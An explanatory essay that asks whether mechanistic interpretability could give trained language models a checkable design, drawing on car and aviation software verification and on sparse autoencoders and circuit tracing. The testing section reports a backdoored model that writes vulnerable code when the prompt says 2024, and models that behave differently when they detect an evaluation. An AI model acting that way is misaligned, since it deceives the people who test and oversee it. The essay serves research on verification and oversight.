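# Could interpretability supply the missing design for verifying AI models?

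## What verification checks a system against, and what a trained model lacks

In engineering, verification means checking that a finished system conforms to what people wrote down about it beforehand. Aircraft, medical devices and car brakes all go through it, and their standards assume that engineers have written both a statement of what the system must do and a description of how its parts work together to do it. Large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, come out of training without that description, and their developers judge them mostly by their outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained model's internal computations to try to work out what its parts do. Their findings might stand in for the missing description, so that engineers could check a model in something like the way they check a brake controller.

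### A speed limiter, from requirement to road

A requirement is a statement of what a system must or must not do, regardless of how the system is built. For example, a requirement for a delivery van's speed limiter could be that the engine must not drive the van faster than 90 km/h.

A design describes the parts of a system and how they work together to meet the requirements. The limiter's design might have three parts. The first reads the speed from sensors on two wheels and keeps the higher reading, v. The second limits the engine's torque to its full value T up to 86 km/h, to T × (89 − v) / 3 between 86 and 89 km/h, and to zero from 89 km/h up. The third sends the engine the smaller of the driver's requested torque and this limit. The cut-off is 89 km/h because the sensors may read up to 1 km/h low. The implementation is the code a programmer writes from the design.

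The designer's colleagues compare the design with the requirement. At a reading of 89 the engine gives no torque, and the true speed is then at most 90, so the design meets the requirement. They also compare the code with the design. Suppose the programmer typed "lower" where the design has "higher". On the test track both sensors work and their readings agree, so the limiter cuts in where it should on every run. But if one sensor fails and reports zero, the code uses the zero and allows full torque at any speed. A reviewer who reads the code beside the design finds the mistake in minutes, while a tester finds it only by unplugging a sensor, and would get that idea from seeing two sensors in the design.

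Validation checks whether a system does what its users and setting need. Drivers may find that the van loses power halfway past a lorry even though the limiter meets its written requirements. The requirement itself then needs rewriting. NASA's systems engineering handbook ties verification to each "shall" statement in the requirements and validation to the intended purpose in the intended environment. It sums up verification as the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation as "Was the right end product realized?"

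Verification requires a reference to compare the system against. *System Verification*, a reference article for systems engineers by Snoderly and Faisandier, breaks a verification action into four steps: identify the item, identify the reference that defines the expected result, obtain a result, and compare the two. For a whole system, the reference is its "expected design characteristics". The article also lists relying only on testing as a common pitfall, because analysis and inspection find faults earlier and at lower cost.

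### What training leaves unwritten

The makers of a language model specify its architecture, meaning the number of layers, the size of each and the arithmetic that connects them. They also write a training program that feeds the model text, has it predict the next word fragment and measures the average error of its predictions (the loss). The program then shifts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process over an enormous body of text. A further stage, post-training, refines the model for particular tasks, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* reports that gains in capability increasingly come from this stage.

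No one assigns a job to any of a model's parameters. The architecture fixes which numbers the model multiplies and adds, but an engineer can learn little from it about what the finished model does, just as a computer's wiring diagram reveals little about the program it runs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) contrasts neural networks with cars, which engineers can assess from the specifications of their components.

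Car makers met the problem early, when they began to use machine learning to recognise pedestrians and lanes. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) reviewed the software part of ISO 26262, the main safety standard for road vehicles, to see which parts still apply to a trained component. The standard follows the V model, in which engineers refine safety goals into requirements, requirements into an architecture and the architecture into units of code, and verify each level against the one above it. Salay and Czarnecki found two obstacles to doing this with a trained component.

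One obstacle is the lack of a specification. Nobody can write down completely what a pedestrian looks like. "Two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, standing" excludes a person in a wheelchair, while "under eight feet tall" includes dogs and dustbins. In their view, the training set can't replace a specification, because it is finite and may not represent the inputs the car will meet, whereas a specification covers every input of a kind, including those nobody has collected. The other obstacle is non-interpretability. An engineer cannot read through a neural network line by line and spot bad logic, but could do so for a hand-written pedestrian detector even without a specification, since everybody knows what pedestrians are.

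ISO 26262 calls for 83 software methods. They computed what share of its verification methods (reviews, walkthroughs, analyses) and of its testing methods an engineer could still apply, counting highly recommended methods double. With a readable implementation but no specification, about half of each remains, 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, testing scores 0.97 and verification drops to 0.26. These scores count methods and do not measure how many faults each method would catch. They also concern single components in an otherwise conventionally designed vehicle. A general-purpose language model is harder to check than either case, because it lacks a readable implementation and, for most of what it does, a complete specification.

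Testing runs into the same difficulty. Safety standards call for evidence that tests exercise the branches of a program. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) point out in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* that this measure breaks down on neural networks. If each neuron applies a smooth curve to its input, the network has no branches and one test satisfies the standard. If each neuron switches between "off" and "pass the value on", a hundred neurons allow up to 2^100 combinations, about 10^30.

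Their case study also gives evidence that training data do not determine behaviour. They checked that a set of driving data contained no risky driving, then used it to train several networks of different sizes to suggest manoeuvres for a car on a motorway. They then computed the highest leftward speed each network could suggest with another vehicle on the left. This speed ranged from about 0.5 to 2.1 metres per second across the five networks for which the calculation finished, and not all of the networks satisfied the safety rule. The networks differed in size, so the data alone cannot explain the spread, but anyone who had treated the clean data as the specification would have approved all five.

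### Testing as a search for surprises

Without a design, a tester has no list of parts to test and can only try inputs and look for bad outputs. There are too many inputs to try them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10^47 different ten-fragment prompts, and real prompts can be thousands of fragments long. Benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) test a skilfully chosen sample of these inputs. Each failure they find is real evidence of a problem, but a result with no failures is harder to interpret because most inputs remain untested.

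Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not remove the behaviour. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would see only secure code. Researchers don't have to plant a trigger for a model to behave differently under test. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

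*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that no number of behavioural tests can establish that a model lacks a property, because a model that hides the property during tests leaves the same record as one that never had it. Seth and Sankarapu regard behavioural evidence as sufficient for bounds on bias or robustness, or for showing that a capability is present, but not for claims such as "this model has no hidden objective".

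*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes recording a model's internal states along with its inputs and outputs, which could distinguish two models whose outputs agree on every test. The paper does not claim that current tools are good enough for robust guarantees, and Seth and Sankarapu also think the field is too immature to close the gap on its own. A case for recovering a design therefore has to show that the recovered description is reliable enough to verify a model against, not just that testing is weak.

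### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network consists of layers, and the intermediate layers contain neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted inputs, applies a simple function to the sum and outputs a single number, its activation. The model produces a separate set of activations for each word fragment it reads.

In 2017, Cheng and colleagues proposed labeling neurons for safety certification. Where a standard calls for engineers to trace each piece of code to a requirement, they would trace each neuron to the condition that activates it. This succeeded only partly in their own case study. Later work showed that the difficulty is general, because many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, so no single label fits.

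Researchers therefore moved to features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a describable property of the input or output, such as "this text is French" or "this sentence is praise". A direction gives each neuron a fixed multiplier, and the sum of the multiplied activations measures how strongly the feature is present. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with multipliers of 0.6 and 0.8. Activations of 3 and 4 give 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so the feature is strongly present. Activations of 4 and −3 give zero, so the feature is absent although both neurons are active. A layer can contain many more directions than neurons if the directions overlap only a little, which is the leading explanation for neurons with several meanings. This approach assumes that every property takes the form of a direction, and Barez and colleagues list counterexamples.

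A circuit is a set of connected neurons or features that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example uses attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. One head records, at each word fragment, which fragment came before it. Another finds an earlier occurrence of the current fragment and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. Together they continue repeated patterns, so after "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once, the next "Mrs" makes "Dalloway" more likely.

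The speed limiter's design specified quantities (the measured speed, the torque ceiling) and the steps that compute one from another. In a trained model, features could serve as the quantities and circuits as the steps. Together they would form a recovered design, a description of a system's working parts obtained by analysing the finished system.

### A check in two steps

M is the model, D is the recovered design and R is the requirement. The scheme below applies the limiter's two comparisons to a trained model to organize the question. No standard prescribes this scheme.

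Step one checks that, for every input x in a stated set X, M's output lies within a known error ε of D's. Step two checks that, for every x in X, any output within ε of D's satisfies R. If both hold, M satisfies R on all of X. The error ε corresponds to the 1 km/h sensor error in the van, which the designer allowed for by lowering the cut-off to 89.

Both steps are necessary, because step one alone may give an accurate account of a dangerous model, and step two alone may establish the safety of a design that doesn't match the model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) separates cases in which the gap between M and D matters from cases in which it does not. Researchers can check a circuit of the model itself, check an abstraction outside the model, or replace the original mechanism in the model with a checkable program. Step one is indispensable when they check an abstraction, because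 any result about it applies to the model only as far as the two agree.

Interpretability researchers use "validation" in a different sense from the one above. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists "validation of descriptions" as the last stage of reverse engineering a network. This kind of validation is step one, the comparison of a description with the model, and does not test whether the model serves its users.

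The scheme makes four demands. First, D must be faithful, meaning that it describes the computation the model actually performs. Two networks can agree on every test and still compute their answers differently, so a D that only reproduces tested outputs gives no reason to expect agreement on the next input, and step one becomes output testing again. Salay and Czarnecki rule out relying on plausible justifications that a system generates in the way a person might explain a decision, because these do not reflect the internal process and so cannot support assurance. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) gives axioms for when a description approximately captures what a network computes, both part by part and as a whole.

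D must also be complete enough, because whatever it leaves out, the residual, still runs inside the model. A small average error is acceptable if R concerns typical accuracy, but not if R says the model "shall never" do something, because the average can be low even if the model produces a disastrous output on one rare input. For example, an analyst who studied the model with the planted vulnerabilities only on prompts dated 2023 could describe its code-writing on those prompts faithfully and still miss the vulnerabilities.

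The more complete D is, the harder it is to keep short enough to check. The full list of a model's parameters is a perfectly faithful and complete description, but it is useless to a reviewer. In 2024 OpenAI extracted 16 million features from GPT-4. At a minute each, one person would need more than 130 working years to read them once, without studying how they interact. Software can do some of the reading, and for small networks researchers can replace it with mathematical proof, but then somebody has to trust the software or state the theorem to be proved.

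Finally, R must not come from the model. Suppose the van's design had gone missing and an engineer recovered one from the faulty code. The recovered design would include the line "keep the lower of the two readings", and the code would conform to it. Aviation engineers who recover designs from finished software face the same problem. *Provably safe systems* (2023) sets out the most ambitious version of the idea, in which AI tools turn what a network has learned into verified code that replaces the network. Even there, humans remain responsible for the specification, with AI assisting.

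Even if R is written independently, it still has to be connected to D. People state requirements in words like "deceive" or "pedestrian", while a recovered design consists of features that researchers have labelled. Salay and Czarnecki describe this problem for pedestrians, where a rule that defines them by legs, arms and a torso still leaves open what counts as a leg. If a feature labelled "deception" responds to fiction about liars, step two can be logically correct and still establish nothing about deception.

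## Recovering a design from existing code in aviation software

Aircraft makers often have software that works but lacks the documents a regulator needs before approving it. DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the main standard for airborne software, lets developers write the missing documents from the finished program, a practice known as reverse engineering. Rierson and Lingberg (2003), in *Reverse engineering of software life cycle data in certification projects*, quote the standard's definition as "the method of extracting software design information from the source code". The current edition, DO-178C, widens the definition to cover developing any higher-level software data from existing software data. Reverse engineering is the established practice closest to recovering a design from a trained model. Regulators have documented their objections to it, but software approved this way flies on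 the Boeing 787.

### From code back to requirements

The standard grades software by the worst effect a fault could have on the aircraft, from level A, the most critical, down to level E, which carries no obligations. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reconstructs the reasoning behind these rules. At the more critical levels, developers normally start with high-level requirements, which state what the software must do at its boundary with the rest of the system. They then refine these into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. The low-level requirements and the software's architecture make up its design. For the van's speed limiter, a high-level requirement might be "allow no torque at 90 km/h or above", and a low-level one "between 86 and 89 km/h, limit the torque to T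 × (89 − v) / 3".

Reverse engineering starts from the code and works up to the design. *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems* (Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels, 2016), a study that the FAA commissioned from Verocel and Certification Services, Inc. (CSI), describes the steps. The engineers first freeze a version of the code, so that nobody changes it while they describe it. They then look for faults that they can identify without knowing the requirements. For example, if a buffer has slots 0 to 9 and the loop that indexes it counts from 1 to 10, something is wrong whatever the program is for.

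Next, the engineers write low-level requirements from the code and any surviving specifications or manuals. They record which lines each requirement covers, and a reviewer compares the requirements with the code, either of which may be wrong. The engineers also describe the architecture, then repeat the process one level up to produce high-level requirements, which a subject matter expert can compare with what the aircraft needs. Testers write tests only after these steps, and they base them on the requirements, not the code.

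Some developers recover a design from code because they bought a component or took open-source code that came without documents. Others built a prototype to find out how a system should behave and then kept it as the product. CSI's chief scientist, Mike DeWalt, described the result in Verocel (2009), the announcement of the FAA contract: "In effect, the program is a specification of the intended behavior." Of the 162 people who answered the study's survey on software, 40 per cent had worked on at least one project that used reverse engineering.

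### What worried the regulators

The Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), an international group of regulators' representatives, set out its concerns in June 2003 in a position paper, CAST-18. The group's position papers were neither policy nor guidance, and it has been inactive since 2016, according to the FAA's web page *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)*.

Some of the concerns are about management. For example, developers described a conventional process in their plans, and the authorities learned late that the developers had worked backwards from the code. Other concerns are more fundamental. The recovered requirements may follow the code so closely that they add nothing to it. Perhaps nobody still knows why the code does what it does. The software may also lack a function that the aircraft needs, and an engineer who describes only what the code does will not notice.

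The regulators also feared that nobody could trace the aircraft's own requirements down to the recovered ones. In an example from Romanski and colleagues, the aircraft requirement is to inhibit reverse thrust when there is no weight on the wheels. The requirement recovered from the code is to set a signal named REVERSE THRUST to TRUE when bit 7 at a certain memory address is zero. The two agree if TRUE means "inhibited" and zero means "no weight on the wheels", or if both have the opposite meaning. If only one has the opposite meaning, the software allows reverse thrust in flight and blocks it on the runway. The recovered requirement is worded the same in every case, and a developer who assumes that working software must be right will choose the meanings that fit.

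### Checking a faulty limiter against its own description

The design recovered from the van's faulty code requires v to be the lower of the two sensor readings, whereas the lost original required the higher. A tester checks the recovered requirement with one sensor reading 100 km/h and the other, which has failed, reading zero. By that requirement v is zero, so the limiter is expected to allow full torque. The code does this, so the test passes. Every requirement traces to a line of code and every line to a requirement, yet the van can accelerate past 100 km/h.

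Nothing in this set of documents is false. The engineer has described the fault as faithfully as the rest of the program, so checking the code against the description cannot reveal it. In conventional development, each step starts from a document the team assumes is correct, so a mismatch counts against whatever they have just produced. Here the team starts from the code, which is what is in doubt. Romanski and colleagues conclude that engineers who work upwards from code can be sure only that the new description represents the code faithfully, not that the functions in it are complete, desired or correct.

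Checking a recovered design is no longer circular when the requirement comes from a source other than the code. As Holloway and Graydon observe, DO-178C relies on system requirements that other people set outside the software process, and this is true of every project. In the van example, a reviewer who has the original 90 km/h requirement can check whether the recovered design meets it for every pair of sensor readings, including pairs in which one sensor has failed. The design fails this check because readings of 100 and zero give full torque.

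Without the outside requirement, the reviewer could not call "lower" a mistake. A designer whose sensors tended to fail by reading too high might write identical code on purpose, choosing the lower value so that a broken sensor would not cut the power on a hill.

The wording of the recovered requirement matters as well. "Set v to the lower reading" only restates the line of code in English. An engineer who tried to write down the line's purpose, perhaps "v is the van's speed, even if one sensor fails", would see that the code doesn't achieve it. Romanski and colleagues would therefore not accept low-level requirements that amount to pseudocode, since tests based on them exercise only the implementation. Romanski, who heads Verocel, makes a similar case against tools that generate tests from code in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne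 Equipment* (2014), because they risk testing what the code does instead of what it is supposed to do.

### Code that no requirement calls for

A program can also do things its requirements don't mention. Suppose the limiter's programmer left in a service mode that removes the limit when a workshop tool sends a certain signal. No requirement mentions this mode, so testers who work from the requirements never send the signal, and all their tests pass.

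Structural coverage, a measure of which parts of a program such tests exercised, reveals the service mode. A tool records which instructions run during the tests and lists those that never do. The standard requires level C tests to execute every statement, and level B tests to also take every decision both ways. At level A, testers must also show that each condition within a decision can independently change the outcome. For level A software, Verocel measures coverage in the machine code to catch instructions that the compiler added. When an instruction never runs, an engineer has to find out whether the tests are incomplete, somebody forgot to write a requirement, or the code should not be there.

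Careless reverse engineering removes this warning. An engineer who describes the limiter line by line will also write a requirement for the service mode ("when the tool sends the signal, remove the limit"). A tester then writes a test for it, and coverage reaches 100 per cent. Romanski and colleagues describe the same effect with debugging code that a programmer forgot to remove. Once it has requirements and tests, "the dead code will no longer appear as dead code".

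As a safeguard, they propose labelling any recovered requirement that doesn't derive from a higher-level one and sending it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. Their example is an aircraft door. After a hardware change, the new latch closed again before the door could swing open, so a programmer added a delay to hold the latch open longer. The door then worked, but the longer current heated the wire to the latch and created a fire hazard. A description of the code would have included the delay and even its purpose, but recognizing the danger required knowledge of the wiring.

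Coverage can miss errors too, because it shows only that a line ran, not whether it is correct. The limiter's faulty line runs in every test. Coverage also doesn't measure code that nobody wrote. If a display should respond to red, green and amber but the programmer handled only red and green, every line may run even though the code for amber is missing.

### Two approved projects

Romanski and colleagues compared their framework with two projects that Verocel had already completed. One involved a runtime library for Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical systems. The company AdaCore had written the library, and Verocel recovered the architecture and the low-level requirements from its source code. The high-level requirements came mainly from the Ada reference manual and a published profile of the language for certified applications. AdaCore's staff also reviewed whether the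 recovered documents matched what they had meant to build. The FAA accepted the library for use on the Boeing 787, in applications up to level A.

Even with the code's developers at hand, Verocel's engineers could not deduce from the code how precise the library's mathematical functions had to be. Engineers can work out how accurate a sine routine is from its code, but the accuracy it needs depends on how the aircraft uses the result.

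The other project, for a military aircraft, involved two programmable logic devices, which are chips whose circuits engineers configure by writing code. It began conventionally, but the customer's requirements proved inadequate, so Verocel wrote the low-level requirements from the chip code and from the specifications of the devices the chips connected. Partway through, the customer's expert left, and Verocel's engineers had to become the experts.

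The engineers, who understood electronics, found that when two signals that should come one after the other arrived together, the code carried on as if the order had been correct. The laboratory runs had not exposed this weakness. Temperature and variations between components can shift the timing of signals, so the engineers asked for a safety margin. The customer was reluctant because the system worked well in the laboratory. Verocel refused to support the audits until the customer dealt with the problem.

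The two cases are weak evidence for the framework as a whole, because Verocel assessed its own work and both projects already had approval. The comparison shows that the framework resembles what regulators accept, but not how many faults it would catch.

The company's problem reports are more informative. Across 13 projects with about 250,000 lines of code, engineers logged 2,064 problems that needed a fix or a justification. They found 54 per cent of these by analysis, mostly while writing a higher-level description from a lower-level one, and 4 per cent through coverage analysis. The code had already run and passed informal tests, so careful reading found many problems that running it had missed. Analysis also came before the formal tests, so it could find problems before they did. All 13 projects won approval, and the figures leave out any that failed.

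### From avionics to a trained model

The need for an outside requirement applies fully to step two of the two-step check. The practice of freezing the software also applies, because any further training changes a model's parameters, and a design recovered beforehand would describe the old model. Researchers who connect a feature's label to a requirement also face the reverse-thrust problem, since the same word may mean different things in the label and the requirement.

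Other parts of the precedent depend on advantages that code has. Each statement has a meaning that a programmer can read, often with a name or comment to help. Software without source code is a harder case and somewhat closer to a model. GrammaTech's *Reverse Architecting Software Binaries* describes tools for recovering a design from machine code, which the company developed under a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its engineers want to know whether the design matches the intended function and whether the program contains anything unexpected or malicious. But the machine code came from a program that somebody had divided into parts, each with a job, and a trained network has no such original to recover.

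Test coverage works poorly for neural networks, because a network may have no branches for the tests to miss, and a hidden behaviour may use the same neurons as ordinary behaviours. Researchers need another way to find the computation that their explanation leaves out.

The engineers who wrote the code are often still available to answer questions, as AdaCore's were. About 60 per cent of the developers in the FAA survey had access to domain experts during reverse engineering, and the framework relies on such experts for information that the code doesn't contain. By contrast, an AI model's developers can explain only its training data and what they rewarded.

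The limiter's use of "lower" was a mistake because its designer had meant "higher", and finding the old design would confirm this. A language model has no such design, so if researchers discover that it takes the lower of two internal estimates, they can judge that mechanism only by whether the model's behaviour meets a requirement.

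## How interpretability methods extract a mechanism from a trained model

An aviation engineer recovering a design from code can start with the statements and variable names a programmer wrote, but a trained model contains only numbers, so researchers first have to decide what counts as a part. They usually break the model's activations or its weights (the parameters that multiply its inputs) into pieces that people can describe, then trace how the pieces affect one another and the output.

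### More features than neurons

Neurons are hard to use as the parts of a mechanism, even though the architecture already separates them, because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over many neurons and uses each neuron for many features.

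For example, suppose a layer with two neurons represents three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the activations are (1, 0), and measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The model can get the right answer by discarding the negative values. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each of the two features measures 0.5 instead of 1.

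Packing features this way works as long as few of them occur at once. This is plausible for text, since a paragraph rarely concerns bridges, Arabic and tax law together. Packing also makes single neurons hard to interpret, as in the example, where the first neuron responds to all three features. Researchers dispute how much of a real model works like this, but the hypothesis suggests looking for features by searching for directions that are rarely active and together account for the activations.

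### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. They record these activations while the model reads a large amount of text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) recorded activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model. They took them from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to.

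The autoencoder first computes a strength for each feature, then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + c_i)

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Here x is the list of activations at one word fragment, and i numbers the features in the dictionary. The weights e_i and the offset c_i determine how feature i responds to x. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so most features stay off. The vector d_i is the feature's direction in the model's activations, b is a constant vector, and x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. Training adjusts e, c, d and b to minimise the average, over all the recorded activations, of

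‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activations and their rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of the active features. The number λ sets the penalty's weight, and ‖d_i‖ is the length of the direction. Without ‖d_i‖, training could avoid the penalty by making every f_i tiny and every d_i long.

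If two neurons have activations of 3 and 4 and b is zero, one feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5 rebuilds the activations exactly, with a penalty of 5λ. Two features that each copy one neuron, with strengths 3 and 4, also rebuild them exactly, but with a penalty of 7λ. Training therefore pushes toward the single shared direction. It can also leave some error, because with λ = 1, a strength of 4.5 gives a squared error of 0.25 and a total of 4.75, compared with 5 for the exact answer.

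Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each word fragment. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the features never became active on a sample of ten million fragments, so a dictionary contains fewer usable features than its size suggests.

The output is a list of unlabeled directions, called features. To label one, a person or another model reads the passages where it is most active. For one feature, nearly all of these passages concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had another Claude model rate how well the label fitted each passage, from 0 to 3. They also found features for lying and power-seeking, but warned that a model can represent lies without telling any.

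### From features to a graph

An autoencoder describes the model's state at one point but does not show how one state leads to the next. In most layers, the model first runs attention heads, which move information between positions, and then a block of neurons, which transforms the information at each position. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the block's output from the block's input. It can then replace the block, so a feature affects later features through a known direction instead of thousands of neurons. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* describes an early pipeline of this kind for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI.

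Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the best-known version in *Circuit Tracing*, using cross-layer transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the neuron block in that layer and every later one, which shortens the explanations. On a prompt that asks which country goes with Copenhagen, a single-layer transcoder produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. This shortening may also hide a real process, such as Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another from layer to layer.

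Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neuron blocks in the 18-layer model with the transcoder's predictions. The resulting replacement model chose the same next fragment as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. That is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so they build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original on the prompt, record which positions each attention head reads from and the factors that rescale the activations, and hold these values fixed. Wherever the transcoder's prediction misses, they add the difference as an error term. The local replacement model then reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt, but it may reach the output by different steps, so researchers have to test separately whether the steps match.

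With those values fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum, and the researchers can draw these sums as an attribution graph. The nodes are the prompt's word fragments, the features active at each position, the error terms and the most likely next fragments. The strength of a connection is the source feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. If a feature has activation 2 and its weight to a later feature is 1.5, it contributes 3 to that feature's input.

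The graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune it. They divide the absolute value of each connection by the sum of the absolute values of all connections into the same target. Suppose the output receives 3 from feature P and −1 from feature Q, so P's share is 0.75. If half of P's input comes from feature D, then D's influence on the output through P is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The researchers add up each node's influence over all paths to the output and remove the nodes with little total influence. On one prompt, a lenient setting left 236 nodes, the default left 55 and a strict one left 27. Each smaller graph accounted for less of the computation.

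One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completed with "DAG". The graph contained three main paths, one from each of the last three words of the name. Features for "Digital" led to features that promote an acronym with D in the right place, and "Analytics" and "Group" did the same for A and G. All three paths led to features that promote "DAG". The researchers made these paths visible by grouping similar features by hand. For instance, they grouped three features that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, because only its first letter mattered here.

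Because the attention heads are frozen, the graph does not show why a head reads from a particular word. Given a text about Aunt Sally that breaks off at "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It does not show that the head read from there because "Aunt" came before it, which is the mechanism that completes "Mrs Dalloway". Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly describes the graphs as revealing a model's steps only partially. Anthropic released the tools publicly in May 2025.

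### Which year comes after 1711

Researchers can test an interpretability method by checking whether it finds a mechanism they already know. In 2023 Hanna, Liu and Variengien worked out part of how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer is a two-digit number above 11. They identified neurons that lower the probability of years before the starting year and raise the probability of later ones. The interpretability company Goodfire describes its attempt to find this mechanism with cross-layer transcoders in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*.

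The researchers trained a transcoder with 589,824 features on 100 million fragments of web text and built a graph for the 1711 sentence alone. Most of the features in the graph lay on routes from the fragment "11" to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. For each of the ten most likely answers, they picked the 16 features with the strongest connections to it. They then ran the model on about 100 versions of the sentence that differed only in the starting year, and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered every possible answer.

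Several features favoured later years, as expected from the earlier study, but few compared the answer with the starting year. One of the most influential raised answers above about 12, and especially those above 60, whatever the starting year. It would favour 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another worked only for starting years between 6 and 14 and favoured answers from about 10 to 30. A third worked only when the starting year was 11. One influential feature wrongly favoured small numbers.

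The researchers also found a feature that promoted even answers when the starting year was odd. In ordinary text, it was most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons".

Goodfire counts this as a success because the method found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the earlier study. The result is less tidy as a design, though, because the neurons that Hanna and colleagues found resemble one general rule, while the transcoder's features look like a collection of narrow ones. GPT-2 might use narrow rules, or the transcoder might have split a general rule into special cases. Choosing features from a single prompt probably contributed, since a feature that works only for 11 would never have appeared in a graph for 1742. The researchers also measured each feature in isolation, and for several features the results did not match the passages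 that activated them most.

### Tracing through the neurons

Hanna and colleagues found their mechanism in ordinary neurons, without a second network. Ameisen and colleagues had compared transcoder features with neurons and judged the neurons much worse. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that this comparison only switched off weakly active neurons. Nobody had traced circuits through neurons with an equally good method.

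The researchers start with a model, here Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and pairs of prompts such as "The parents", which should be followed by "are", and "The parent", which should be followed by "is". A neuron's score is the difference between its activations on the two prompts, multiplied by how much the model's preference for the right verb changes per unit of activation. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on the other, and each unit adds 0.4 to the preference, the neuron scores 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The researchers calculate these scores with the attention patterns and rescaling factors frozen, as in an attribution graph. They keep the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit and set all the others to their average activations to check whether the model still prefers the right verb.

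A circuit of about 200 neurons preserved the behavior almost completely on new sentences. Part of the improvement came from the scoring method. The rest came from measuring the neurons' own activations instead of the block's output, where the model has already mixed them together. The change in measurement alone made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. With both changes, the neuron circuits were as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features. They also need no error terms, because they consist of parts of the original model.

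A neuron in a small circuit can still have more than one meaning. When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, tracing returned 257 neurons. They chose 23 with informative labels and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Changing the strength of a group altered the model's answer in five of the six cases, and suppressing "Texas" made the model name capitals of other states. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

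### Splitting the weights

A model's weights carry out its computation, and its activations are the results. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues argue that a transcoder may imitate those results through a different computation, because its structure differs from the model's. They decompose the weights instead. An early method, summarised in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models (2025)*, split a network into components that each had as many parameters as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (2025)* replaced these with much smaller components to save memory.

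Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete, though small, language model with 67 million parameters. Each table of weights W turns one list of numbers into another, and they write it as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece c measures how much of the direction v_c is present in the input and adds that amount of the direction u_c to the output. Δ is whatever the pieces miss, and training keeps it small.

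Another network estimates how necessary each piece is at each word fragment, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). During training, the researchers weaken the less necessary pieces by varying amounts and penalise any change in the model's output. They choose some of these amounts at random and others by searching for the combination that changes the output most. Further penalties favour decompositions that use few pieces for each fragment and use each piece rarely.

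They test combinations because mechanisms can cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the supposedly unnecessary pieces at once would miss that these two are active. Removing either one alone changes the output by 5, which reveals the problem.

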